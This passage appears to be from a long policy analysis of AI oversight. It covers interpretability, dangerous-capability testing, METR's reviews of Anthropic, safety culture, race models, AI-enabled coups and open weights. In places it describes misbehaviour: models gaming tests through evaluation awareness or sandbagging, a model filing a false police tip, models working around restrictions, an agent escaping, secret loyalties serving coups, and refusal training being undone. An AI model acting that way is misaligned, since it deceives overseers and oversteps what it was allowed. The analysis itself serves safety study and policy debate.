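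Interpretability could show whether a model cares about people or has only learned to sound caring. It might also distinguish a model that is trying to work out what is right from one that holds a fixed moral view. MacAskill prefers the first kind because it may correct its own mistakes even if its moral reasoning is somewhat flawed, whereas a model with a somewhat mistaken fixed view is more likely to keep it. He doubts that companies will build such models, since they want predictable products that avoid controversy. If he is right, companies will probably use interpretability mainly to make models more obedient. Obedience has advantages too, because people can correct an obedient model if its values turn out to be bad.

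The same tools can limit the power of the people who control AI. A model with a secret loyalty could help an insider seize power, and an auditor who found the loyalty in time could prevent this. But the auditor has to be independent of the insider, and tools that read activations require access to the model's internals, which the developer controls if the model is unpublished. If OpenAI bought Goodfire, a leading developer would also own a company that builds these tools, although a partnership might leave the tools available to others.

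Outsiders with enough access to a model could also check whether its values match its developer's public claims. If they didn't, governments and customers could object before they depended on the model. Current tools are too unreliable to certify a model's values, but they might expose a clear lie by the developer.

Interpretability may also affect how people treat AI systems. MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital, so early decisions about their rights could matter enormously. He also expects companies to train AI systems not to ask for rights. If they do, a model's statements about its own welfare will be poor evidence, and researchers will need to examine its internals. Finding a representation of pain wouldn't show that a model feels pain, because it needs one just to understand a story about an injury. Evidence that the model represents itself as being in pain, and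 acts to avoid that state, would be more informative but wouldn't prove that it feels anything. A developer could also use interpretability tools to suppress signs of distress without changing their cause.

| Who can use the tools on frontier models | Survival effect | Trajectory effect |
|---|---|---|
| The developer alone | Probably positive, perhaps one or two percentage points if the tools improve; negative if clean results lead to reckless use. Moderate confidence in the direction, low in the size. | Small to moderate, in either direction. It strengthens the developer's control, whatever the developer's values. Low confidence. |
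| The developer and independent auditors | Probably somewhat more positive, because a developer can't so easily ignore a warning that others have seen. Moderate confidence in the direction. | Probably positive, because auditors can look for planted loyalties and check claims about a model's values. Low confidence. |

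## Evaluating models for danger

Auditors can test how a model behaves even if they can't read its internals. An evaluation measures what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a dangerous virus, or what it tends to do, such as cheating when a task is hard. Evaluations make people safer only if the results change what a developer or government does.

In the virus case, testers might compare how well novices plan the work with and without the model. Someone has to set a threshold for how much help is too much. If the model crosses it, the developer can add a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks questions about viruses, or delay the release until the safeguard works. A government can also block the release if it has the legal power. This process fails if the test misses the danger, the threshold is wrong, or the people in charge ignore the result.

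### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to respond to a test result in a set way. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed one for all frontier developers:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, along with any similar models.
3. Other developers hear about the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
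4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work only when they have reached agreed safety thresholds.

Companies could follow the scheme voluntarily, sign an agreement, or share an auditor who would alert all of them. A government could also make the scheme compulsory.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that leading AI companies should test for dangerous capabilities, and 93% agreed that the companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous ones. The threshold for a pause is hard to set, because pauses are so disruptive that they should be rare, but a threshold that is too high lets dangerous models through. Alaga and Schuett do not say where to set it. They also expect problems with competition law, since rivals would be agreeing to withhold products.

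A threshold also has to leave time to respond. Suppose safeguards take six months to build, so a developer sets the threshold six months of progress short of real danger. If progress then doubles in speed, the developer has only three months to build them.

Anthropic's if-then commitments are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The third version dropped the promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if the company couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Thresholds sometimes need updating because the tests behind them become too easy, but a threshold does little to constrain a company that can rewrite it just as its models approach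 it.

### Mandatory testing

A law could give the final decision to the government instead of the company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants a regulator similar to the US Federal Aviation Administration. Government testers, or qualified private ones that the government authorises and inspects, would have to test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the first three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas.

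The accompanying proposal, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would also require developers to publish regular risk reports and have at least one independent evaluator publish a review of them. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

These proposals would make testing compulsory, but they would require less than the 2023 scheme once a model fails. Rivals with similar models wouldn't have to stop, and the government's power would cover deployment rather than training. A model can be dangerous before its release, when only its developer is using it. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. Amodei's more recent plan for pacing AI development would let the government block training runs too.

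The details of a law could make the power to block nearly useless. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government would have had to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Evaluations usually show that a model could contribute to a catastrophe if somebody misused it or if safeguards failed, and rarely that a catastrophe is imminent. The draft would also have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz did not consider it clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei has accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft better.

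At the rates of safety progress Bostrom assumed, if a failed test led to a 126-day delay just after AGI arrived, the risk of catastrophe would fall by about six percentage points. If the test has a 50% chance of detecting the danger and the government has a 50% chance of acting on it, the expected reduction is 1.5 points. Congress would have to pass the law first, and Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

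### What evaluations have shown and missed

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. This reason becomes weaker as models become more capable. The reviewers gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought its report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment.

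METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how people used the model, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly speeding up AI research before it can do all of it.

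By November, METR thought this was probably happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. Scores on Anthropic's main index of capabilities were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration.

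In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version of the report and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's uncertainty range is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a threshold like this works better if it applies whenever there is a substantial chance that the company has crossed it.

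METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November estimate, judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. METR's review may have hastened this admission, but the filing alone doesn't show that Anthropic changed its plans.

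Measuring these abilities is also becoming harder. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's best tests of research tasks have saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for the tests to detect further improvement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty with public models. Tests of a model can also miss failures in the safeguards around it. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse.

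### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that suspects a test may not change its behavior, but a misaligned model could behave well whenever it suspects one, so that its results look like an aligned model's. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned and misbehaves in half of the tests it doesn't suspect. If it never suspects a test, five clean results reduce the chance of misalignment to under 1%. If it suspects 96% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, it misbehaves in only 2% of all tests, and five clean results reduce the chance only to 18%.

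A hundred clean results would bring the chance down to about 3%, but only if the model's suspicions in different tests are independent. If the same giveaway appears in every test, the extra tests add very little evidence. Evaluators would therefore gain more from making tests more realistic than from adding artificial ones.

Evaluation awareness casts much less doubt on a bad result than on a good one. A model that misbehaves even when it suspects a test probably behaves at least as badly elsewhere, unless it treats the scenario as harmless fiction. So failures are still worth acting on, but passing tests is a poor reason to give a model more freedom.

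Models could also hide their abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic acknowledges as limitations of its risk assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes and that models may have stronger hidden capabilities. Sandbagging is the greater threat to METR's October conclusion, which depends mainly on the models being too weak to cause a catastrophe. Evaluators can partly check for both problems by watching how models behave in real use, or by suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested, as Anthropic's researchers did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

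### What embedded assessors may see and publish

An outside evaluator who visits only before a release sees what the developer chooses to show. In September 2026, Amodei promised to embed evaluators in Anthropic, as regulators place supervisors in banks. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff received company hardware, a workplace, and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk team. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of these arrangements and of METR's earlier work vary considerably.

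| Evaluation | What the evaluators could see | What the developer could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of misalignment risk at Anthropic | Only the internal version of the risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
| METR's November assessment of acceleration at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews over 11 weeks | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |
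| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Nearly the same systems as Anthropic's risk team | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Even when evaluators have the right to publish, readers may not be able to check their conclusions. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in November, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a legitimate safety concern, but it also coincides with Anthropic's commercial interests. METR could share its main conclusions freely and list the important evidence it had to leave out, so readers know what they can't check.

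Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants, and the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed strong social ties between some of its staff and AI company employees, and it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it used AI tokens that Anthropic supplied for free.

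People also move between the two organisations. Benton announced a move from Anthropic's safety team to METR in September. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. Former employees may sympathise with their old colleagues, but they also know where to look for problems. Gyges identifies a weakness that is harder to excuse, which is that METR depends on an invitation and lacks the legal powers that bank supervisors have.

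These weaknesses support the charge of "safetywashing", or using safety work to make a risky product look responsible. A developer that would have hesitated to release a model may go ahead because an outside evaluator has called the risk low. Gyges writes that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

The best reply is that outsiders can't object to a danger they don't know about. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's estimate with Amodei's own calls to slow down. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) uses the same estimate to argue that the public could stop the companies or the companies could choose to stop. Without METR's work, critics would have had only Anthropic's statement that the factor was below two.

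Published evaluations can therefore encourage a release and also give people reasons to oppose it. METR accepted in its May, October and November reviews that the risk was low or very low, so the reviews don't show how Anthropic would treat an evaluator who called it high. A legal duty to publish evaluations and respond to them would make safetywashing harder, because the developer could no longer end its arrangement with the evaluator after a bad report.

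### Who gains knowledge and the power to block

Evaluations give a few outsiders unusual knowledge of advanced AI. METR has studied internal AI use at four competing companies, and its president described recent incidents to a US Senate subcommittee (Painter 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Such knowledge helps people outside the companies take part in decisions about AI. But if governments and companies all rely on the same small group of evaluators, they will all miss whatever that group misses. Using several evaluators with different methods and independent funding would be safer.

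Mandatory testing would give governments even more power. A government could threaten to block a model unless its developer removed safeguards against mass surveillance. It could also approve a friendly company's model and delay a critic's. Amodei wants to limit this power to the four risks he identifies and add protections against political favouritism. Those protections depend on courts and legislatures being willing to overrule the government.

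The largest companies might gain too. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that the 2026 proposals would prompt new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance.

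The exemptions for smaller companies address part of this charge well. Anthropic would apply its rules only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The financial limits matter more for start-ups, because many could afford a training run of that size without coming near either one. On the earlier assumptions about H100s, such a run takes 2,900 chips for 100 days, which would cost about $14 million at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

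Companies just above the limits would still be at a disadvantage to larger ones. If testing and reporting cost $50 million a year, this would be 10% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.1% for one that earns $50 billion. The exemptions also mean that a small company could build a dangerous model without having to test it. Evaluators could reduce the disadvantage by publishing standard tests that any company can run cheaply. Sacks's accusation is a good reason to keep large companies from writing the standards, but a weak reason to exempt them from testing.

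Published scores can also affect the race between companies. A rival that learns Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed may cut its own safety work to catch up. In one mathematical model of an AI race, information about rivals raises the risk of disaster. Scores for how often agents cheat could have the opposite effect, because customers may choose models that cheat less. Evaluators could publish safety results in full and give details of capabilities only to governments, but the public would then be less able to judge how urgent the danger is.

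The proposed tests largely omit the properties that matter most for the long-run future. Amodei warns that AI could help somebody seize power by surprise, but the four risks that mandatory testing would cover include neither seizing power nor having bad values. A model could pass every test because it obeys its developer perfectly, and then help that developer take over a government.

Evaluators could test for this by giving a model unlawful orders in a realistic scenario, or by looking for secret loyalties. But a government with the power to block models for having the wrong values could impose its own values on all of them. A reasonable compromise is to require developers to publish the results but not let the government block a model because of them, except perhaps when the model has a secret loyalty that its developer didn't disclose.

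| Arrangement | Survival effect | Trajectory effect |
|---|---|---|
| Developers test their own models and set their own thresholds | Probably positive but small; negative if clean results encourage reckless releases. Low confidence. | Close to neutral, because developers keep both the knowledge and the decision. Moderate confidence. |
| Embedded assessors publish their findings | Positive, perhaps by up to a percentage point if their findings change decisions. Moderate confidence in the direction, low in the size. | Probably slightly positive, because outsiders learn more; weaker if a few evaluators depend on the companies. Low confidence. |
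| Governments require testing and can block models | Positive, perhaps one or two points if governments use the power well. Moderate confidence in the direction, low in the size. | Small to moderate, in either direction. It limits what companies can do alone, but governments could abuse the power and large companies could shape the tests. Low confidence. |

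## Safety culture inside AI companies

Outside evaluators can publish warnings, but the people who train a model usually notice problems first and can act on them sooner. Whether they speak up, and whether anyone listens, depends on the company's safety culture.

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in a report on the Chernobyl disaster, and later defined it as the attitudes and characteristics that make safety an organisation's overriding priority. Aviation has a similar tradition. In 1977 two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. A flight engineer had asked whether the other plane was clear of the runway, but the captain dismissed the question and continued the take-off. Airlines now train junior crew to challenge captains. American pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the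 regulator usually waives the penalty for an honest error.

Attitudes are hard to observe from outside a company, but four of their results are easier to check:

- **Incident reporting:** staff report accidents and near misses, and the company quickly tells anyone affected.
- **Authority to stop work:** named people can halt a training run or a release, and executives can't simply overrule them.
- **Protection for dissenters:** employees can object, inside the company or in public, without losing their jobs or their shares.
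- **Honest risk reports:** the company publishes what its staff believe about the dangers, including what they don't know.

### The race model

A company that stops work can fall behind in the race to build advanced AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how this competitive pressure affects safety.

In the model, n teams compete to build AI first. Each has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, ranging from 0, when teams don't care who wins, to 1, when they consider a rival's success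 as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

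s = μ / (en),

or at total safety if this exceeds 1. More teams mean more risk, because each has a smaller chance of winning anyway and so less to lose by cutting corners. Enmity makes victory more valuable. A high μ makes the race safer, because skill then matters more than skimping.

If everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team must cut its safety to just below s − Δ to win, where s is the leader's safety level. Standing aside is worth s × (1 − e) to the second team, where e is the enmity between the teams, so it stays out only if the leader's safety is at most Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the highest safety level that keeps the second team out is 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster.

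The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these probabilities of disaster when μ = 2:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information about how capable teams are does harm because it lets them see when cutting precautions would help them compete. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to compensate, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind.

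There are exceptions. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk falls from 56% to 42% when each team knows its rival's capability as well as its own. With μ = 5 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. This is because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

### When one careful company helps

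Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team responds to competition in the same way, but their model can also be used to work out what happens when one company takes full precautions regardless of competition. The results below assume that enmity is 0.5 and that every company knows every company's capability. In the three-company races, the second company is 0.3 behind the leader in capability, and the third is 0.1 further back.

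| Position of the careful company | Risk if it competes like the others | Risk if it never cuts precautions |
|---|---|---|
| First of two, ahead by 0.3 | 40% | 30% |
| First of two, ahead by 0.4 | 20% | 40% |
| First of three | 40% | 80% |
| Second of three | 40% | 20% |

A careful leader with only one rival loses if its lead is below 0.5, but this can make the outcome safer. When the lead is 0.3, the rival can win at a safety level of just under 0.7, compared with the 0.6 the leader would have chosen under pressure. With three companies, the careful leader can't win, the other two compete with a gap of only 0.1, and the winner's safety level falls to 0.2.

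More surprisingly, the last row shows that a company in second place does the most good by refusing to race, because the leader then has to worry only about the third company and can be safer. This works only if the leader believes the second company won't race.

The model leaves out a lot, including a careful company's ability to share its safety methods, make rivals less hostile or persuade a government to regulate them all. Real precautions also don't trade off against speed at a fixed rate. Telling the police about an accident or letting an employee criticise the company barely slows it down. Competition is therefore a poor excuse for hiding an incident, though it is a reasonable one for not stopping alone.

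### What happened in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable". In October, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken other unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

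The suspension was a serious response, but the delay is worrying because a more capable model could do a lot of damage in two months. Anthropic also chose for itself when to tell the public. In October, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, joined 400 scientists in an open letter calling for an international regulator and public disclosure of AI breaches (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

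The authority to stop work has weakened. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in February. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such pledges by the summer, and some of the four companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors do. The index also recommends that OpenAI's leaders lose their power to override its Safety Advisory Group, and finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

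The race model gives some support to Amodei's plea for flexibility, because stopping alone does the most harm when a company is at or near the front with close rivals, as Anthropic is. But employees could also cite the old promise when they thought the company should stop. They can't use the conditional calls for a pause that replaced it in the same way, because, as the Future of Life Institute notes, no company has committed to move first. OpenAI's pause in September shows that a leading company will sometimes stop anyway, at least after an agent has escaped.

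Several employees have resigned in protest. In February, researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic left within days of each other (Barrett 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). In September, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (reprinted in Revkin 2026, *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*). His warning carries some extra weight because he had been building the models, so he had less reason than a safety researcher to think safety work important.

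*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) describes his departure as unusual because key staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. It is alarming that people in such positions believe this, but it is a good sign that they can say so and keep their jobs. Meta compares badly on openness to dissent. Its whistleblowing policy is reasonable on paper, but the Future of Life Institute criticises the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

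David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI bears more directly on risk reports, because Robinson led the writing of the company's own. Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Resignations are a biased sample, since satisfied employees rarely speak publicly about their employer. Still, a company should worry when the person responsible for describing its risks to the public resigns.

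In the *AI Safety Index*, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The governance grade covers company structure and the treatment of whistleblowers, and the existential safety grade covers plans for controlling much more advanced AI.

| Company | Overall | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C− | D |
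| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

Evidence collection for the index ended on 3 June, so it doesn't cover the false tip or the autumn resignations. The index also relies partly on companies' own accounts, and five of the nine answered its survey. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, so a company can lose marks for disagreeing with the institute that employs the graders. The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their letter grades.

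On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It said Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the company's dropped commitment to pause. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), and the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

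The statement is compatible with Anthropic's first place in the index, since the top-ranked company in a dangerous industry can still be dangerous. Amodei's argument about authoritarian states explains why Anthropic competes, but it is less reassuring about what would make the company stop.

### Whether careful people should stay

In an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that each company must win because only it can be trusted. He also quotes Coxon, who told *Time* that many of his colleagues had accepted the race as inevitable and simply tried to make their own work as safe as possible. If Coxon is right, protecting dissenters isn't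 enough, because people who are free to object may no longer expect objecting to make a difference.

Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Insiders can also notice incidents that no outsider would hear about. If the most worried employees leave, the company loses the people most likely to object. Suppose 30 members of a 100-person team would oppose a reckless launch. If 20 of them resign and only 2 of their 20 replacements would object, the number of objectors falls to 12.

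The loss is smaller if the objectors never get their way. Outside evaluators can also use former insiders' knowledge, as METR can use Benton's. For people who leave, Bengio has in mind LawZero, a nonprofit he founded that aims to build AI that is safe by design. He says that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He has an interest in recruiting these people, but LawZero would also let them continue doing technical research.

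The effect also depends on who leaves and from where. If the best researchers leave every leading company together, the whole race slows, but if they leave only the most careful one, its rivals catch up. Forethought argues that researchers have a reason to decide soon, because their choice of employer gives them major influence now, but they will lose most of it once AI automates their work and companies no longer need to take a threat to resign seriously.

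Bengio's argument is strongest for people who mainly work on making models more capable, since they contribute directly to the race and often have little influence on safety. It is weaker for someone who can halt a release or who writes the risk reports. That person might decide in advance what would make them resign, such as an executive overruling them on a serious danger, so that they don't get used to each new compromise.

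### Who decides what the models value

A company's culture also affects the long-run future through the values the company gives its models. Developers write down how a model should behave, as Anthropic does in its constitution for Claude, and train the model accordingly. The people who write these documents decide, for example, whether the model should obey its user, follow the law or refuse to take part in something cruel. If one company's AI became powerful enough to shape the world, these choices could last for a very long time.

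Forethought therefore suggests empowering responsible actors, meaning people who are cooperative, humble and morally serious, and who don't seek power for themselves. It models the value of the future as the product of how well humanity does on several independent challenges, such as sharing out space and treating digital minds well. If humanity achieves 60% of what is possible on each of five challenges, the future is worth 0.6⁵, or about 8% of the best feasible one. If better leaders raised each score by a tenth, to 66%, the future would be worth 12.5% of the best feasible one, an increase of about 60%.

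The same multiplication makes bad leadership very harmful. If every score fell to 54%, the future would be worth only 4.6%. So it matters a lot whether a company that looks responsible really is, and whether it will stay that way under new leaders or owners.

A reputation for safety can make an AI company more powerful. Talented researchers prefer to work for a company they trust, customers give its models more access, and regulators may watch it less closely. If this helps a careful company overtake reckless ones, humanity's chance of survival probably rises. But the company may end up with more power than anyone else, and its employees may be slow to suspect leaders they admire.

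A company's values can lead it to refuse a customer's demands, but it may still not know how its customers use its models. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. But when reporters asked Amodei about the model's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how it had been used. He maintained that the use didn't violate Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

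### AI-enabled coups

Anyone who tries to seize power today depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, examines how advanced AI could remove this obstacle. It identifies three dangers:

- **Singular loyalty:** AI systems obey an individual leader instead of the law or an institution. A president could replace reluctant soldiers with them.
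- **Secret loyalties:** a model appears to serve its users but covertly serves whoever tampered with its training. If an army adopted it, that person could take control of the army.
- **Exclusive access:** a small group has sole use of models with extraordinary skill in strategy, cyberwarfare or weapons development. An executive could reserve the best model for a few allies and tell nobody what it can do.

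Ordinary safety culture helps against secret loyalties and exclusive access, because both could begin inside an AI company. If a plot needs 20 engineers and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 88%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only three engineers, the chance falls to 27%. Automating AI research therefore removes potential whistleblowers just as the models become more useful for seizing power. It could also let a secret loyalty spread if a compromised model helps train its successors.

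Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose strong rules on how people may use AI, such as requiring models to follow the law and refuse requests that would help a coup. Companies would enforce the rules with robust testing, including tests for hidden loyalties, which better interpretability tools might one day detect. They would also need information security tight enough to stop even senior executives from retraining the most capable model, or using a version without safeguards, unless other people approve and the action is logged.

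Restricting access to a model's weights makes theft less likely, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice abuse. A company can reduce this problem by letting more people see the logs than can change the model, and by giving outside assessors some of that access. Governments can add checks by buying military AI from several providers and having more than one branch of government oversee it.

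These checks could also make AI takeover less likely. Somebody planning a coup would have to trust AI systems with weapons and could hardly ask a large human staff to supervise them. If the systems were misaligned, they would already have the power they needed to take over. Preventing the coup would then affect human survival as well as the long-run trajectory.

Without binding rules, a good safety culture is weak protection against a company's own leaders. A chief executive can dismiss dissenters, promote loyal staff and rewrite the company's commitments. Four leading companies have already weakened their commitments. Checks on executives work only if the executives can't remove them, so the most important checks probably need to be backed by law or an independent board.

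| Form of safety culture | Survival effect | Trajectory effect |
|---|---|---|
| One leading company is much more careful than its rivals | Probably within a point of zero. Positive if it has a large lead or others copy it, negative if it hands the lead to careless rivals. Low confidence. | Potentially large, in either direction. Better people may write the most powerful model's values, but nobody else may be able to check them. Low confidence. |
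| All leading companies report incidents, protect dissenters and publish honest risk reports | Positive, perhaps by up to a percentage point, at little cost in speed. Moderate confidence in the direction, low in the size. | Probably slightly positive, because insiders can expose abuses of power. Moderate confidence in the direction. |
| All leading companies also accept binding limits on their own executives | Positive, and somewhat larger if coups would often lead to AI takeover. Low confidence in the size. | Probably positive and possibly large, because the limits make a coup harder whoever runs the company. Moderate confidence in the direction. |

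## Policy on open model weights

Policy on open model weights is largely a trade-off between preventing monopoly and preventing misuse. Once a model's weights are public, no executive can reserve it for a small group of allies, who could use exclusive access to help stage a coup. But publication also means that nobody can cut off a terrorist who has downloaded the model.

### What release allows, and why nobody can undo it

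People who use a closed model send their requests to computers that the developer controls, so the developer can screen requests, keep records, ban accounts, repair a faulty safeguard or withdraw the model. It can do none of this when people run their own copies of an open model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study from Britain's AI Security Institute, also describes the benefits of open weights. Users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their own work, and rely on a version that no company can change or retire.

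Running a large open model is fairly cheap. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter it needs 1.6 terabytes of memory, or at least 20 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $40 an hour. A newspaper, a hospital or a criminal gang could afford this.

Users can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can usually reverse this training easily. Sometimes asking again a few times is enough, as AISI's testers found when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused their hacking tasks.

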